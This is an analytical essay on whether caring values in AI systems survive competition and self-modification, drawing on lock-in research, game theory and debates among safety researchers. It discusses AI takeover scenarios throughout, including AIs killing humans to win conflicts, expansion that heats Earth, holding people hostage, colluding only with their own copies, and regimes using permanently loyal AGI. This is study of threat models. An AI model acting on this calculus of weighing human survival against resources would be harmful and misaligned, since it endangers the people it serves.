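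If the combined loss starts at 3.3 percent and halves with each generation, the careful lineage permanently keeps about 94 percent of its relative standing. Even if the loss falls much more slowly, to half its starting value in the second generation, a third in the third and so on, the lineage keeps about 62 percent after a million generations. An agent can therefore survive high initial losses if later checks get easier fast enough.

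Values that resist self-modification might not resist selection, because the successors an agent must check improve along with its ability to check them. A superintelligence could probably work out in minutes how to give a human-level mind the right goals, but doing the same for its own successor would be much harder. Suppose a neural network, which gets its abilities from training rather than from rules people wrote, has come to want paperclips. It may understand no better than its makers how its internal connections produce that goal. If it builds an entirely new kind of successor, it may again have to solve much of the problem of giving a mind the right goals.

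I would be a mistake to settle this by assuming that either minds or methods improve faster.

### Possible minds, consistent minds and a single ruler

Three general arguments seem to show that values will escape competition anyway.

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. This implies that for every capable power maximizer there could be an equally capable mind with kinder goals, but not that the two would be equally easy to build or reproduce. In the worked example, the careful agent and its tolerant rival may be equally intelligent in every generation, but the careful one still spends resources on checking.

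The second argument starts from consistency. In his talk, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and others can exploit them. A theorem in economics implies that an agent is safe from such losses only if it acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. An agent that wants its successors to have influence, whatever else they want, also has a consistent utility function. Others can't exploit it in this way, and its goal is easier to satisfy than most because so many different successors would do. Competition therefore need not reward perfect fidelity, even though maximizers normally protect their utility functions.

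The third argument is that a singleton could forbid reckless designs. Two replies are that a singleton may never form, and that it may be unable to control settlers who have left at close to the speed of light. A third reply is that selection would continue inside the singleton as its departments and programs competed for influence, and that a singleton that suppressed all such competition might decay. This reply is weaker, because a human body keeps tens of trillions of cells working together, usually for decades, and a singleton could compare its parts with stored originals.

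### Selection on values and selection on planning

An agent may compete well because it directly wants things that make it grow, or because it plans well enough to pursue them as a means to something else. Each can make up for a lack of the other. Selection can therefore make a population more competitive by changing what its members want or by making them more patient and consistent planners. Only the first is bound to reduce how much they care about the value.

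The earliest advanced AIs may be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans. Among such agents, those that happen to want growth will do better than those that care about something else, so selection will act largely on their values. Once all the remaining competitors plan well, their values will affect their growth much less, and selection will mostly favour better planning.

How much caring remains depends on how many generations pass before agents that care learn to postpone their spending and keep their values stable. If they lose 5 percent of their relative standing in each generation until then, they will have 60 percent of their original standing left after 10 generations and 0.6 percent after 100.

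People who expect AI to become good at designing AI very quickly tend to think that a handful of generations will be enough. But digital minds may think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a single year of muddling through could contain many generations of competition. By the end of that year, few agents that want to preserve anything might be left.

### How to keep values fixed

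Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, could hold values in place for an extremely long time. They call a feature of the world locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future has dropped, so that far fewer outcomes have a real chance than before. Values are locked in when powerful agents hold only a few of the values they might have held and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

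Forethought illustrates the technical proposal with a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it. It puts all military and police machines under the AGI's control, and stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places. As the working versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they are still faithful. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court interprets the United States Constitution.

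Checking each version against the original matters because small errors can add up. If every version only had to agree 99 percent with the one before, the hundredth might agree only 37 percent with the first. If every version has to agree 99 percent with the first, the errors can't accumulate. But the original may be unable to understand successors far more advanced than itself. A power without rivals could forbid designs that the original can't check, but a power with rivals might then lose to one that built them.

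The proposal is therefore most convincing when competition has already stopped. It shows how a singleton might keep its values, but it doesn't show that one of many competing agents could keep both its values and its share.

Lock-in may also take hold gradually. Forethought describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. The point of no return could then come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. Individuals might also lock in their own beliefs. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who edits their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith.

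Lock-in doesn't require a dictator. If people can design the preferences of the next generation, they may pass on the moral views of their own time, and so end a process in which newcomers improve on their elders. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how norms develop in a population that uses AI frequently, and highlights a risk of lock-in when the AI's values don't adapt as people's values change. An AI that preserves its values perfectly may therefore preserve mistakes that its makers would later have corrected.

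Forethought expects the variance in how good the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. This limits how permanent lock-in could be, but a billion years would still give a regime ample time to do whatever it wants with the resources within its reach.

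### Stable agents in unstable populations

Since an agent can keep its values and still lose its share, reflective and evolutionary stability can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | A rare rival cannot spread | A rare rival can spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents would keep their values** | Protectors that build only protectors and refuse to trade with anyone else | Protectors that build only protectors but trade with everyone |
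| **Agents would not keep their values** | Workers that grow fast because of a drive to work that they would gladly remove | Protectors that don't mind whether their successors protect anyone |

The protectors in the top row differ only in how they treat outsiders. As in the earlier example, refusing to trade with a newcomer that reinvests everything can slow it enough to keep it from spreading, while trading with it lets it outgrow them. Reinvestors also outgrow the protectors in the bottom right, and some of those protectors' own successors stop protecting.

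The workers resemble those in Bostrom's scenario of all work and no fun. As long as they can't edit their own minds, a rare worker with a taste for music falls behind, so the population stays as it is. If they all become able to edit themselves, nearly all of them may remove their drive to work on the same day. Evolutionary stability doesn't prevent this, because it only protects a population against rivals that start out rare. But if one worker in a million keeps the drive, and enjoying life slows the others' growth by a fifth, the descendants of those few will match the others in number after doubling about 100 times.

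## Would a very small amount of caring survive?

The protector in the opening example gives up a fifth of its growth. People who expect humans to survive among far stronger AI systems often have in mind AIs that care much less, just enough to leave people alive if this takes a tiny share of their resources. Such an AI could want something else entirely for the rest of the universe. But if competition removes even this small amount of caring, people who can neither offer the AIs anything nor threaten them would have little left to rely on.

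The share might be tiny. For example, if AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, letting Earth keep its usual light would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight they could otherwise collect. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares this to asking the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no, and AIs would likewise need a reason to give up even so small a share.

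In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much AIs would give up in total by keeping humans alive after a takeover. He imagines the AIs' industry expanding so fast that it would kill people as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans. He estimates that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

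Delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore lose one part in 60 billion of everything the AIs could eventually own, well within Greenblatt's limit of a billionth. Leaving Earth intact might mean a delay of up to three years, still within the limit. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers might take only a trillionth of the total.

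### Kindness toward whoever happens to exist

Christiano uses "kindness" for caring about whether weak agents that already exist get what they want. He measures an agent's kindness by the fraction of its resources it would spend on helping them. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people need not be kind in this sense, since it might replace the existing people with happier ones.

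Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures. As he understood them, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were about 90 percent confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. Christiano saw no good reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed. If a mind's preferences are a jumble of many separate desires, at least a trillionth of them may well be kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for seeming kind.

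According to Christiano, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a long list of accidents that AIs wouldn't share, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that a long list suggests kindness is common, because other minds would have accidents of their own. This is a good reply if each accident adds a little kindness by itself, but not if kindness needs several of them together.

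Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human desires while our ancestors were not very clever, and more evolution after they became clever might have removed their kindness, but developers keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. He agreed that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its developers train it long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability.

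Even a kind AI might want something else that is incompatible with human survival. People, for example, spend some money on protecting animals but much more on eating them. Christiano set such cases aside. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that sparing humans takes so few resources that even tiny preferences for or against it would matter more than those resources.

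### Would humans recognise it?

Soares accepts that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would choose that way. An AI could go by people's momentary wishes, what they say they want, or what they would want after long reflection. If it just granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well.

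Soares also questions whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. Someone may therefore pass up even a very cheap option because a slightly better one is available at the same price.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. He argued that someone who tries to help a weaker species and learns that it hates the plan will try something else, and that it takes little philosophy to see that the creatures don't want to die. Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random values might reshape existing humans to suit itself instead of killing them.

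Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects the concept of kindness to break down as a mind becomes more powerful. People today make no sacrifices to their ancestors' sky gods because they no longer think such gods exist, not because they have become harsher. A superintelligence might likewise stop thinking in terms of "existing agents" and their "preferences". Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would want to end the lives of people who wish to go on living.

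Another commenter explained why love between friends seems safer than love of animals. Over thousands of years, people who suffered from clumsy care complained, and often had the power to make others change. Dogs have no such power, so people who love dogs breed them to be prettier and more obedient. Humans would be in the dogs' position among far stronger AIs, so kindness between equals is a poor guide to how AIs would treat us. A kind AI could avoid much of this trouble by giving people some resources and leaving them alone, since it wouldn't have to work out what they really want.

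### Slight preferences and small budgets

An agent that cares slightly about something may still spend none of its resources on it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. If both take up the same room in the basket, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples.

About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). Waiting a year to set out would put about four of them out of reach. An AI that weighs Earth against those four galaxies may choose the galaxies, even though they are a tiny fraction of the total.

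Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that leads an agent to set aside a billionth of its resources even after it learns how rich it is. People often behave this way. Few would kill everyone on Earth, or a planet of aliens, to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought this habit was unlikely to carry over to a superintelligence, because ignoring the size of the stakes would make it less capable in general. Greenblatt saw no reason to be sure that advanced minds care only about how much matter is arranged the way they prefer.

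Competition might favour AIs that still value extra wealth when they are already rich. In Blume and Easley's model of a growing economy, traders like that keep saving longest. Such an AI would be especially reluctant to give up a galaxy to satisfy a slight preference. But it could also have a separate, fixed budget for humans, and setting aside a billionth of its wealth would hardly slow its saving.

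### Does selection remove slivers?

In a 2024 online discussion, Eli Tyre argued that very small amounts of caring are especially likely to erode under competition. He expected many AI systems to build further AI systems, some of which would care about humans slightly more than others. The systems best at seizing resources, and at building successors that do the same, would multiply. He thought caring about human welfare was unlikely to help with either. He concluded that humans would survive only if the early AIs cared about them at least slightly and AIs learned to coordinate before many generations of selection had passed.

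Greenblatt answered that an agent that cares mostly about long-run power can do whatever it takes to keep that power. A small extra concern for humans wouldn't make it less competitive, so selection wouldn't remove the concern. This is Christiano's patience argument applied to very small amounts of caring. Tyre had already acknowledged that patient AIs could postpone acting on their values, but he expected selection to act more on values while AIs were still poor planners.

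A third participant asked whether Greenblatt himself cared mostly about long-run power. Greenblatt said yes, perhaps 98 percent, meaning power for values like those he would hold after reflection. The questioner objected that evolution often eliminates creatures that pursue long-run power, because they must survive the short run first, and said that humans became nice because they had to live in tribes. Greenblatt replied that an agent able to follow this argument would look after its short-run survival too. He added that he was claiming only that agents focused on long-run power would not disappear, and that others might persist as well.

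Another commenter suggested that coordination might remove leftover kindness. AIs that stay separate may keep a harmless old value that nobody has bothered to delete, whereas AIs that merge or agree on common aims might remove it. Suppose ten out of 1,000 equally rich AIs would each give a millionth of their resources to humans. Together they would give one part in 100 million of the total, ten times Greenblatt's upper estimate for keeping people alive. A fair merger would preserve that offer, but a merger that dropped minor aims for simplicity would not. If the AIs stayed separate, however, the other 990 might destroy what the ten want to protect.

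### A hundred and fifteen doublings

The growth model gives a rough test of whether selection would remove a very small amount of caring. If caring lowers an agent's growth rate by a fraction c, its standing relative to an agent that reinvests everything halves after 1/c doublings. The result therefore depends on how many doublings are still to come.

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, or about 19 trillion watts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so matching its output would take 44 doublings. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, while Ord puts at least 10²¹ within reach. Going from one star to either number takes about 70 more doublings, for a total of about 115. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but if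 the average star gave off a twentieth as much light, the total would fall by only about four doublings.

| Cost of caring | Standing relative to a full reinvestor after 115 doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% | one eight-millionth of the original |
| 5% | one fifty-fourth |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| One millionth | 99.992% |

These illustrative figures assume steady exponential growth, though the speed of light would slow growth between galaxies. The rows differ so much that small errors in the inputs hardly matter. An agent that gives up 5 percent of its growth loses nearly everything relative to its rivals, while one that gives up a millionth loses less than a hundredth of a percent. Greenblatt's reply to Tyre holds up well here, even for an agent that doesn't postpone its spending.

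Value drift may endanger slivers of caring more than selection does. If each doubling involved a redesign with a 1 percent chance of accidentally deleting the sliver, only 31 percent of lineages would still have it after 115 doublings. An agent can reduce such losses by checking its successors, but one that would spend only a millionth of its resources on humans has little reason to spend more than that on ensuring its successors do the same. So Tyre could be right that slivers erode, even if selection hardly affects them.

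### When the price of protection jumps

In the table, protecting humans always takes the same tiny fraction of growth, but it may take much more at certain moments, such as during a fight for control. Christiano grants in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. A moderately advanced civilization, by contrast, could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. A very small amount of caring would therefore do the least good early on, when humans can still fight back.

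In the 2024 discussion, Greenblatt described another such moment. If AIs race to expand their industry and can't coordinate, the heat it produces could make Earth deadly, and people would need huge shelters. An AI that cares about humans only a millionth or a billionth as much as about everything else might be unwilling to spend the resources to build them.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, a small fraction of the warming effect of greenhouse gases. But if energy use kept growing by 1 percent a year, Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, or about 14 doublings. Their formula gives about 12°C of warming after ten doublings and more than 100°C after 14. An AI economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that point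 in 14 years. Moving industry into space would avoid most of the heating, but an AI in a race might not wait for that.

Suppose that after those 14 doublings each of 8 billion people needs 10 kilowatts for a sealed, cooled shelter. That is 80 trillion watts in total, more than four times what the world uses now. The AIs would have about 310,000 trillion watts, so the shelters would take roughly one part in 3,900. AIs willing to give up only a millionth of the power they had at that point could shelter only 31 million people. A millionth would be enough for everyone after eight more doublings, but almost everyone would have died by then.

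A single AI in control of everything could easily provide the shelters, because they would take only a tiny part of the resources it will ever own. An AI with rivals can't count on owning those future resources. Diverting one part in 3,900 for a while would barely weaken it, but pausing its industry while people moved into the shelters could weaken it far more. A month's pause would lower its relative standing by about 6 percent if its rivals double their resources every year, and by half if they double them every month. An AI without rivals would lose only one part in 60 billion from the same pause.

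Pausing wouldn't keep Earth cool if the rivals carried on. Redwood Research points out that a fast expansion would happen if some of the AIs wanted it, unless the others coordinated with them or fought them. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans.

### Contests after growth ends

The calculation also stops at 115 doublings, when no unclaimed territory is left. Selection may continue after that for as long as rivals take territory from each other. Suppose they fight over territory once a year and a caring agent does a millionth worse each time. Its standing relative to its rivals halves in about 700,000 years and falls to 1/22,000 of its starting value after ten million years, which is much less time than the youngest stars will shine.

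An agent can avoid most of this loss by protecting a fixed population instead of spending a fixed fraction of its wealth. If humans need only one star out of 2 × 10²¹, and providing it weakens their protector by the same proportion, the protector's relative standing would take more than 10²¹ years to halve. Competition might then reduce a generous share for humans to the bare minimum they need without eliminating it.

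The fraction of resources given up by sparing Earth can be much larger in a local contest. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so AIs competing for building material near the Sun would give up far more than a billionth by leaving it alone. An attacker might also want the Sun in particular, or use the people around it as hostages. Such contests may be rare if star systems are much easier to hold than to conquer. Otherwise, the total wealth of the universe is a poor guide to how much it takes to protect one place in it.

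### Putting numbers on survival

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt estimated about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive after a takeover. He gave a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be competing in an industrial race, or never get around to acting on such a minor aim. Together, these estimates give about a 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He also gave a 30 percent chance of a much larger motivation, above one part in a thousand. Including the people an AI might kill to win power, he estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.

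In a 2026 response, John Clark Levin expected either relatively few deaths or extinction, with about 89 percent of people dying on average. He thought humans would fight back, so AI industry would be unlikely to kill them by accident. An AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly while caring just enough to spare them. A very small amount of caring would then have to outweigh a real military advantage, and that is much harder than outweighing a month's delay.

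These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt called his notes low-effort. In later comments he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 to 35 percent. He gave only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping people alive for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave about a 75 percent chance that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, for instance because aliens who care about humans might one day give the AIs something in return. So most of his optimism comes from trade, which doesn't require the AIs to care about humans.

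## When does caring help an agent compete?

The protector in the opening example gives up a fifth of its income, so it would keep pace with its rival if it earned 12.5 percent a year instead of 10. Other agents might make up the difference if they prefer to trade with, lend to or fight alongside an agent that cares. The protector could even gain more from caring than it gives up. A power maximizer would want the same advantage, but could get it only by caring or by convincing others that it cares.

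### A conscience that others can see

The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a known blusher has a great advantage when others are deciding whom to trust, even though a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar. In Frank's model, people develop tastes that help them commit to actions that will later look unattractive, such as keeping a promise that is no longer convenient.

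Suppose two people can start a business in which either could embezzle without leaving a trace. If both are honest, each earns 5. An embezzler with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner nothing, and two embezzlers earn 2 each. A conscience is a handicap if nobody can tell who has one, because an embezzler earns more than an honest person would with the same partner. If everybody can tell, honest people choose each other as partners and earn 5 each, while embezzlers can only partner with other embezzlers and earn 2.

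If people can tell who is honest only through an effort that lowers their payoff by 1, honest people and embezzlers coexist. An honest person who checks partners gets 4. One who trusts everybody gets, on average, 5 times the share of honest people in the population, which is more than 4 when that share is above 80 percent. Honest people therefore stop checking when the share is above 80 percent, which lets embezzlers do well, and check when it is below, which makes embezzlers do badly. As a result, the population tends to return to about 80 percent honest.

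A conscience is an advantage here because partners can judge a person's character better than they can monitor the person's actions. If they could see every transaction, they would catch embezzlers at once, and a selfish partner would be as safe to work with as an honest one.

### What agents want and what they gain

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this kind of reasoning into a general method that economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, agents choose their actions according to what they want, which may include other agents' welfare, but selection acts on what they gain, such as money or offspring. An agent that cares may pass up the most profitable action available and still gain more than a selfish agent would, because others treat it differently.

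Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that caring can help an agent compete in a very wide range of games. Their main theorem assumes that agents can see each other's preferences, that they can vary their actions continuously (like how hard to work), and that payoffs change smoothly with those actions. Each agent does the best it can by its own preferences, given what the other does, and types with higher payoffs become more common. In almost every such game, and for almost every way of departing from self-interest, some amount of the departure raises the agent's own payoff. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population of pure payoff maximizers.

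To see why, let x be an agent's own action, y the other agent's action, π the agent's material payoff and t the strength of its departure from self-interest. A small departure changes the payoff at the rate:

dπ/dt = (∂π/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dt)

A self-interested agent has already chosen the x that is best for it, so a slight bias that shifts x a little has almost no direct effect on its payoff, and the first term is zero. The second term comes from the other agent's reaction to that shift, and it is almost never exactly zero.

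The useful bias in the theorem can be altruism or spite, depending on the game. Heifetz and colleagues point out that if a little of one helps in some game, a little of the other hurts. One of their games shows both cases. Each agent's payoff is x(a − by − x), where x is its own effort, y is the other agent's effort, and a and b are constants. If b is −0.9, each agent's effort raises the return on the other's, as with two firms whose products work together. If b is 0.9, each agent's effort lowers the return on the other's, as with two firms that want the same customers. Suppose that one firm counts half of the other's payoff as its own, or out of spite subtracts half of it, while the other firm is self-interested. The payoffs in the table are scaled so that two self-interested firms would earn 100 each.

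| | Biased firm earns | Other firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Products work together, firm cares | 107 | 131 |
| Products work together, firm is spiteful | 86 | 79 |
| Products compete, firm cares | 81 | 131 |
| Products compete, firm is spiteful | 106 | 79 |

When two firms' products complement each other, the caring firm works harder, and the other firm works harder in response. When the products compete, the caring firm holds back and its rival expands in response. Caring can therefore help agents that are building something together, but hurt agents that are dividing up a market or a galaxy.

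Even in the first row, the other firm gains more than the caring firm. This doesn't matter in a large population, where a caring firm that earns 107 outgrows the many self-interested firms elsewhere that earn 100. But if there are only two firms, the caring one loses share. A world with a few very powerful AIs may be closer to the two-firm case, and caring could then make an AI richer but less influential.

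Heifetz and colleagues also conclude that an owner can gain by hiring someone with different preferences to play on the owner's behalf. So an owner who wants only money might do well to build an AI that really cares about a trading partner, provided the partner can see that the AI cares and that the owner won't overrule it.

### Clear glimpses and blurred ones

The theorem doesn't cover games in which agents choose between a few separate actions. Suppose two agents meet once, and each can help the other or not. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so both get 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. A self-interested agent never helps, because helping leaves it 1 worse off whatever the other does.

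Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007, according to Heifetz and colleagues, that self-interest is not stable in games like this if players can see each other's preferences. Newcomers who help only their own kind get 0 when they meet the selfish majority, the same as members of the majority get with each other. When two newcomers meet, they recognise each other and get 2 each, so newcomers spread.

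Newcomers can gain from helping each other even if they rarely see each other's preferences. If each has only a 1 percent chance of seeing the other's preferences, and helps only when it is sure, two newcomers still gain 0.02 each on average whenever they meet, and selfish agents can never exploit them. Dekel and his colleagues found that even a rare signal can upset an equilibrium if it fully reveals preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that a signal that carries almost no information can't do this, however often agents receive it, as long as each player would strictly lose by switching alone. If newcomers are rare and the signal is unreliable, nearly everyone who looks like a newcomer is selfish, so helping them is a waste.

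Noise is less harmful when actions vary continuously. Heifetz and colleagues gave an example in which overconfidence survives selection even though agents see each other's type with a random error of limited size. The example does not show that kindness would survive too.

If preferences are completely hidden, others can't react to them, so caring has only its direct effect, which can't be positive. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied this case in a finite population whose members meet at random in groups of two or more, choose among a continuous range of actions and get diminishing returns from them. They found that self-interest is globally stable in a large set of such environments, meaning that selection leads to it from any starting mix. They also found that self-interest may be unstable if people can see one another's preferences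 and interact in subgroups.

### "What if everyone did this?"

Hidden caring can still survive if agents that care tend to meet each other. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out how much. They describe an agent torn between its own payoff and the question of what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from doing x when the other agent does y. The agent maximizes:

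U(x, y) = (1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x)

An agent with k = 0 is purely selfish. An agent with k = 1 always does what would be best if both agents did the same, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

In the helping game, helping lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, but if both helped, each would be 2 better off than if neither did. Helping changes the agent's utility by −(1 − k) + 2k = 3k − 1, so the agent helps if k is more than one third. More generally, if helping lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, the agent helps when kb > c.

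Selection depends on how helpers' payoffs compare with non-helpers'. Let p be the chance that a helper meets another helper, and q the chance that a non-helper meets one. Helpers get 3p − 1 on average and non-helpers get 3q, so helpers do better if 3(p − q) > 1. Alger and Weibull call the difference p − q, measured when one type is very rare, the index of assortativity. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when agents meet only their own type. Their main result is that the stable k equals this index.

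Full siblings have an index of one half if couples form at random and each child is equally likely to take after either parent. Helpers among them do better than non-helpers by 3 × ½ − 1, or 0.5. Half-siblings have an index of one quarter, so helpers do worse by 0.25. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton found the corresponding rule for genes, which is that a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where r is the degree of relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Alger and Weibull named the agent with the stable k after him.

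Agents with the same values can also meet more often than chance without sharing genes. If some business partners acquire their values at school, the index is the fraction of graduates who go into business with a former schoolmate. In hunting communities where some young men move away after training, it is the fraction who stay. Helping that gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper would survive if more than a third stayed. Copies of one AI system might also deal mostly with each other. Their index could be close to 1, and they would help each other whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, but this would not make them help anyone else.

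Alger and Weibull assume a very large population whose members meet in pairs they don't choose, play a game in which both have the same options, and can't see each other's preferences. Under these conditions, the agent with the stable k withstands any rare newcomers who would behave differently, provided it always has a single best choice. If nearly any preferences can arise, newcomers can displace a type that reliably behaves differently from the agent with the stable k.

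Among full siblings in the helping game, an agent with k = 0.9 behaves the same as one with k = 0.5, so selection doesn't favor either one. Selection narrows the range of k further when agents can contribute a little more or less. Suppose two agents pay for something they share. Each unit costs its contributor 1, and an additional unit benefits each agent by 20 divided by the total already contributed. Two selfish agents contribute 10 each, two agents with k = 0.5 contribute 15 each, and two with k = 1 contribute 20 each.

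Asking "what if everyone did this?" is also different from caring about the other person. Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with an example they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In one country, everyone always chooses action A, which earns each person half a point when two of them meet. If one person chooses B instead, that person gets 1 point and the other gets 2. If both choose B, neither gets anything. A selfish visitor always chooses B, which gives each local 2 points. A visitor with k = 1 chooses B only 40 percent of the time, because that would be best if everyone did the same. The locals then get 1.1 points on average, less than they get from the selfish visitor.

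The stable k can also vary across a single agent's relationships. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be highly moral within the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. An AI could likewise be generous to its copies and ruthless to everyone else, in which case its generosity to copies would be poor evidence of how it would treat people.

### Agents that choose their partners

Real agents often decide whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) replaces fixed matching with a model in which agents can leave one partner for another. When preferences are visible, the model favours agents that play efficiently, making the most of what the pair can produce together. When preferences are hidden, it favours agents that play efficiently and are also "parochial", the paper's term for strongly preferring their own kind. Agents end up sorted by their visible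 labels, and those that share a label cooperate fully if some of them may be both parochial and efficient.

Partner choice can therefore create the clustering that Alger and Weibull assume. But the agents that do best are clannish. They create a lot of value together and have no reason to share it with outsiders.

| Preferences | Who meets whom | What selection favours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
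| Visible, smooth game | Random | Some bias, kind or spiteful | Heifetz and colleagues |
| Visible, few actions | Random | Not self-interest, if it leaves both worse off than they could be | Dekel and colleagues |
| Hidden | Random | Self-interest | Ok and Vega-Redondo |
| Hidden | Like meets like | The k that equals the index of assortativity | Alger and Weibull |
| Hidden | Agents choose | Efficient agents that prefer their own kind | *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* |

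### Does competition make agents kind?

In a December 2025 talk, published as a transcript in January 2026, Millidge argued that fierce competition among many AIs might produce values that people would recognize. He was replying to a fear he takes from Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, that such competition would turn every AI into the same kind of power maximizer.

Millidge observes that human values themselves came out of harsh competition. A group whose members work together is much stronger than the same individuals fighting one another, so competition rewards cooperation. Cooperating groups then need ways to stop members from taking advantage, and anger at cheats serves that purpose. Friendship gives people allies who will help them when they are in trouble. Societies later turn these drives into ideas such as duty, charity and justice, and teach them to children. Tolerance can also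 be an advantage, because it lets people who disagree about almost everything trade instead of fighting. He suggests that AI societies might reinvent much of this for the same reasons.

Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they are very diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. He compares this to weaker parties banding together when someone is about to take over. The plankton are good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but a varied population of agents could still consist entirely of power maximizers.

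He gives several conditions for cooperative values to develop:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can stop any one of them.
- Agents can gain by trading or working together.
- They remember how others behaved, and expect to meet them again.
- They can communicate well enough to organise.
- They can't afford to calculate the best moment to cheat in every situation, so they rely on general rules like "don't steal".

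He adds that cheating must be possible, because much of human morality exists to prevent it.

The helping game shows how much the third condition matters. If two agents meet only once, neither helps. Suppose that after each meeting there is a chance w that they meet again, and that each helps at first and then copies what the other did last time. Two such agents get 2 per meeting over an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings. An agent that never helps gets 3 from its first meeting with one of them and nothing afterwards. Helping does better if 2/(1 − w) > 3, so w must be more than one third. This is the same threshold as for k, the chance of meeting one's own kind.

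Millidge is unsure whether AIs will meet his conditions. Some might become much stronger than others, although he notes that even the strongest AI can be weaker than all the others together. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers would have less to trade than two people with many interests. AIs might also merge instead of trading. But they could cooperate far better than humans if they can pass thoughts directly to each other, remember every past betrayal and inspect each other's code.

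### Cooperating without caring

The agents in the repeated game need not care about each other to help. A power maximizer that expects to meet its partner again would help for the same reason. This was one commenter's main objection to Millidge's talk. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits, like the firm that keeps a river clean only for its customers, will stop soon after the benefits end, whether it acts from habit or works out the benefits each time.

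The commenter compares such habits to a child's rule of asking its parents for lifts, which the child drops once it stops being useful. Human affection lasts longer because evolution built it into people, so they go on loving friends who can no longer do anything for them. Competition can therefore produce real caring, as it did in humans, but it did so in animals that couldn't have worked out the benefits of friendship for themselves. An AI clever enough to work them out might get the same benefits without valuing its friends.

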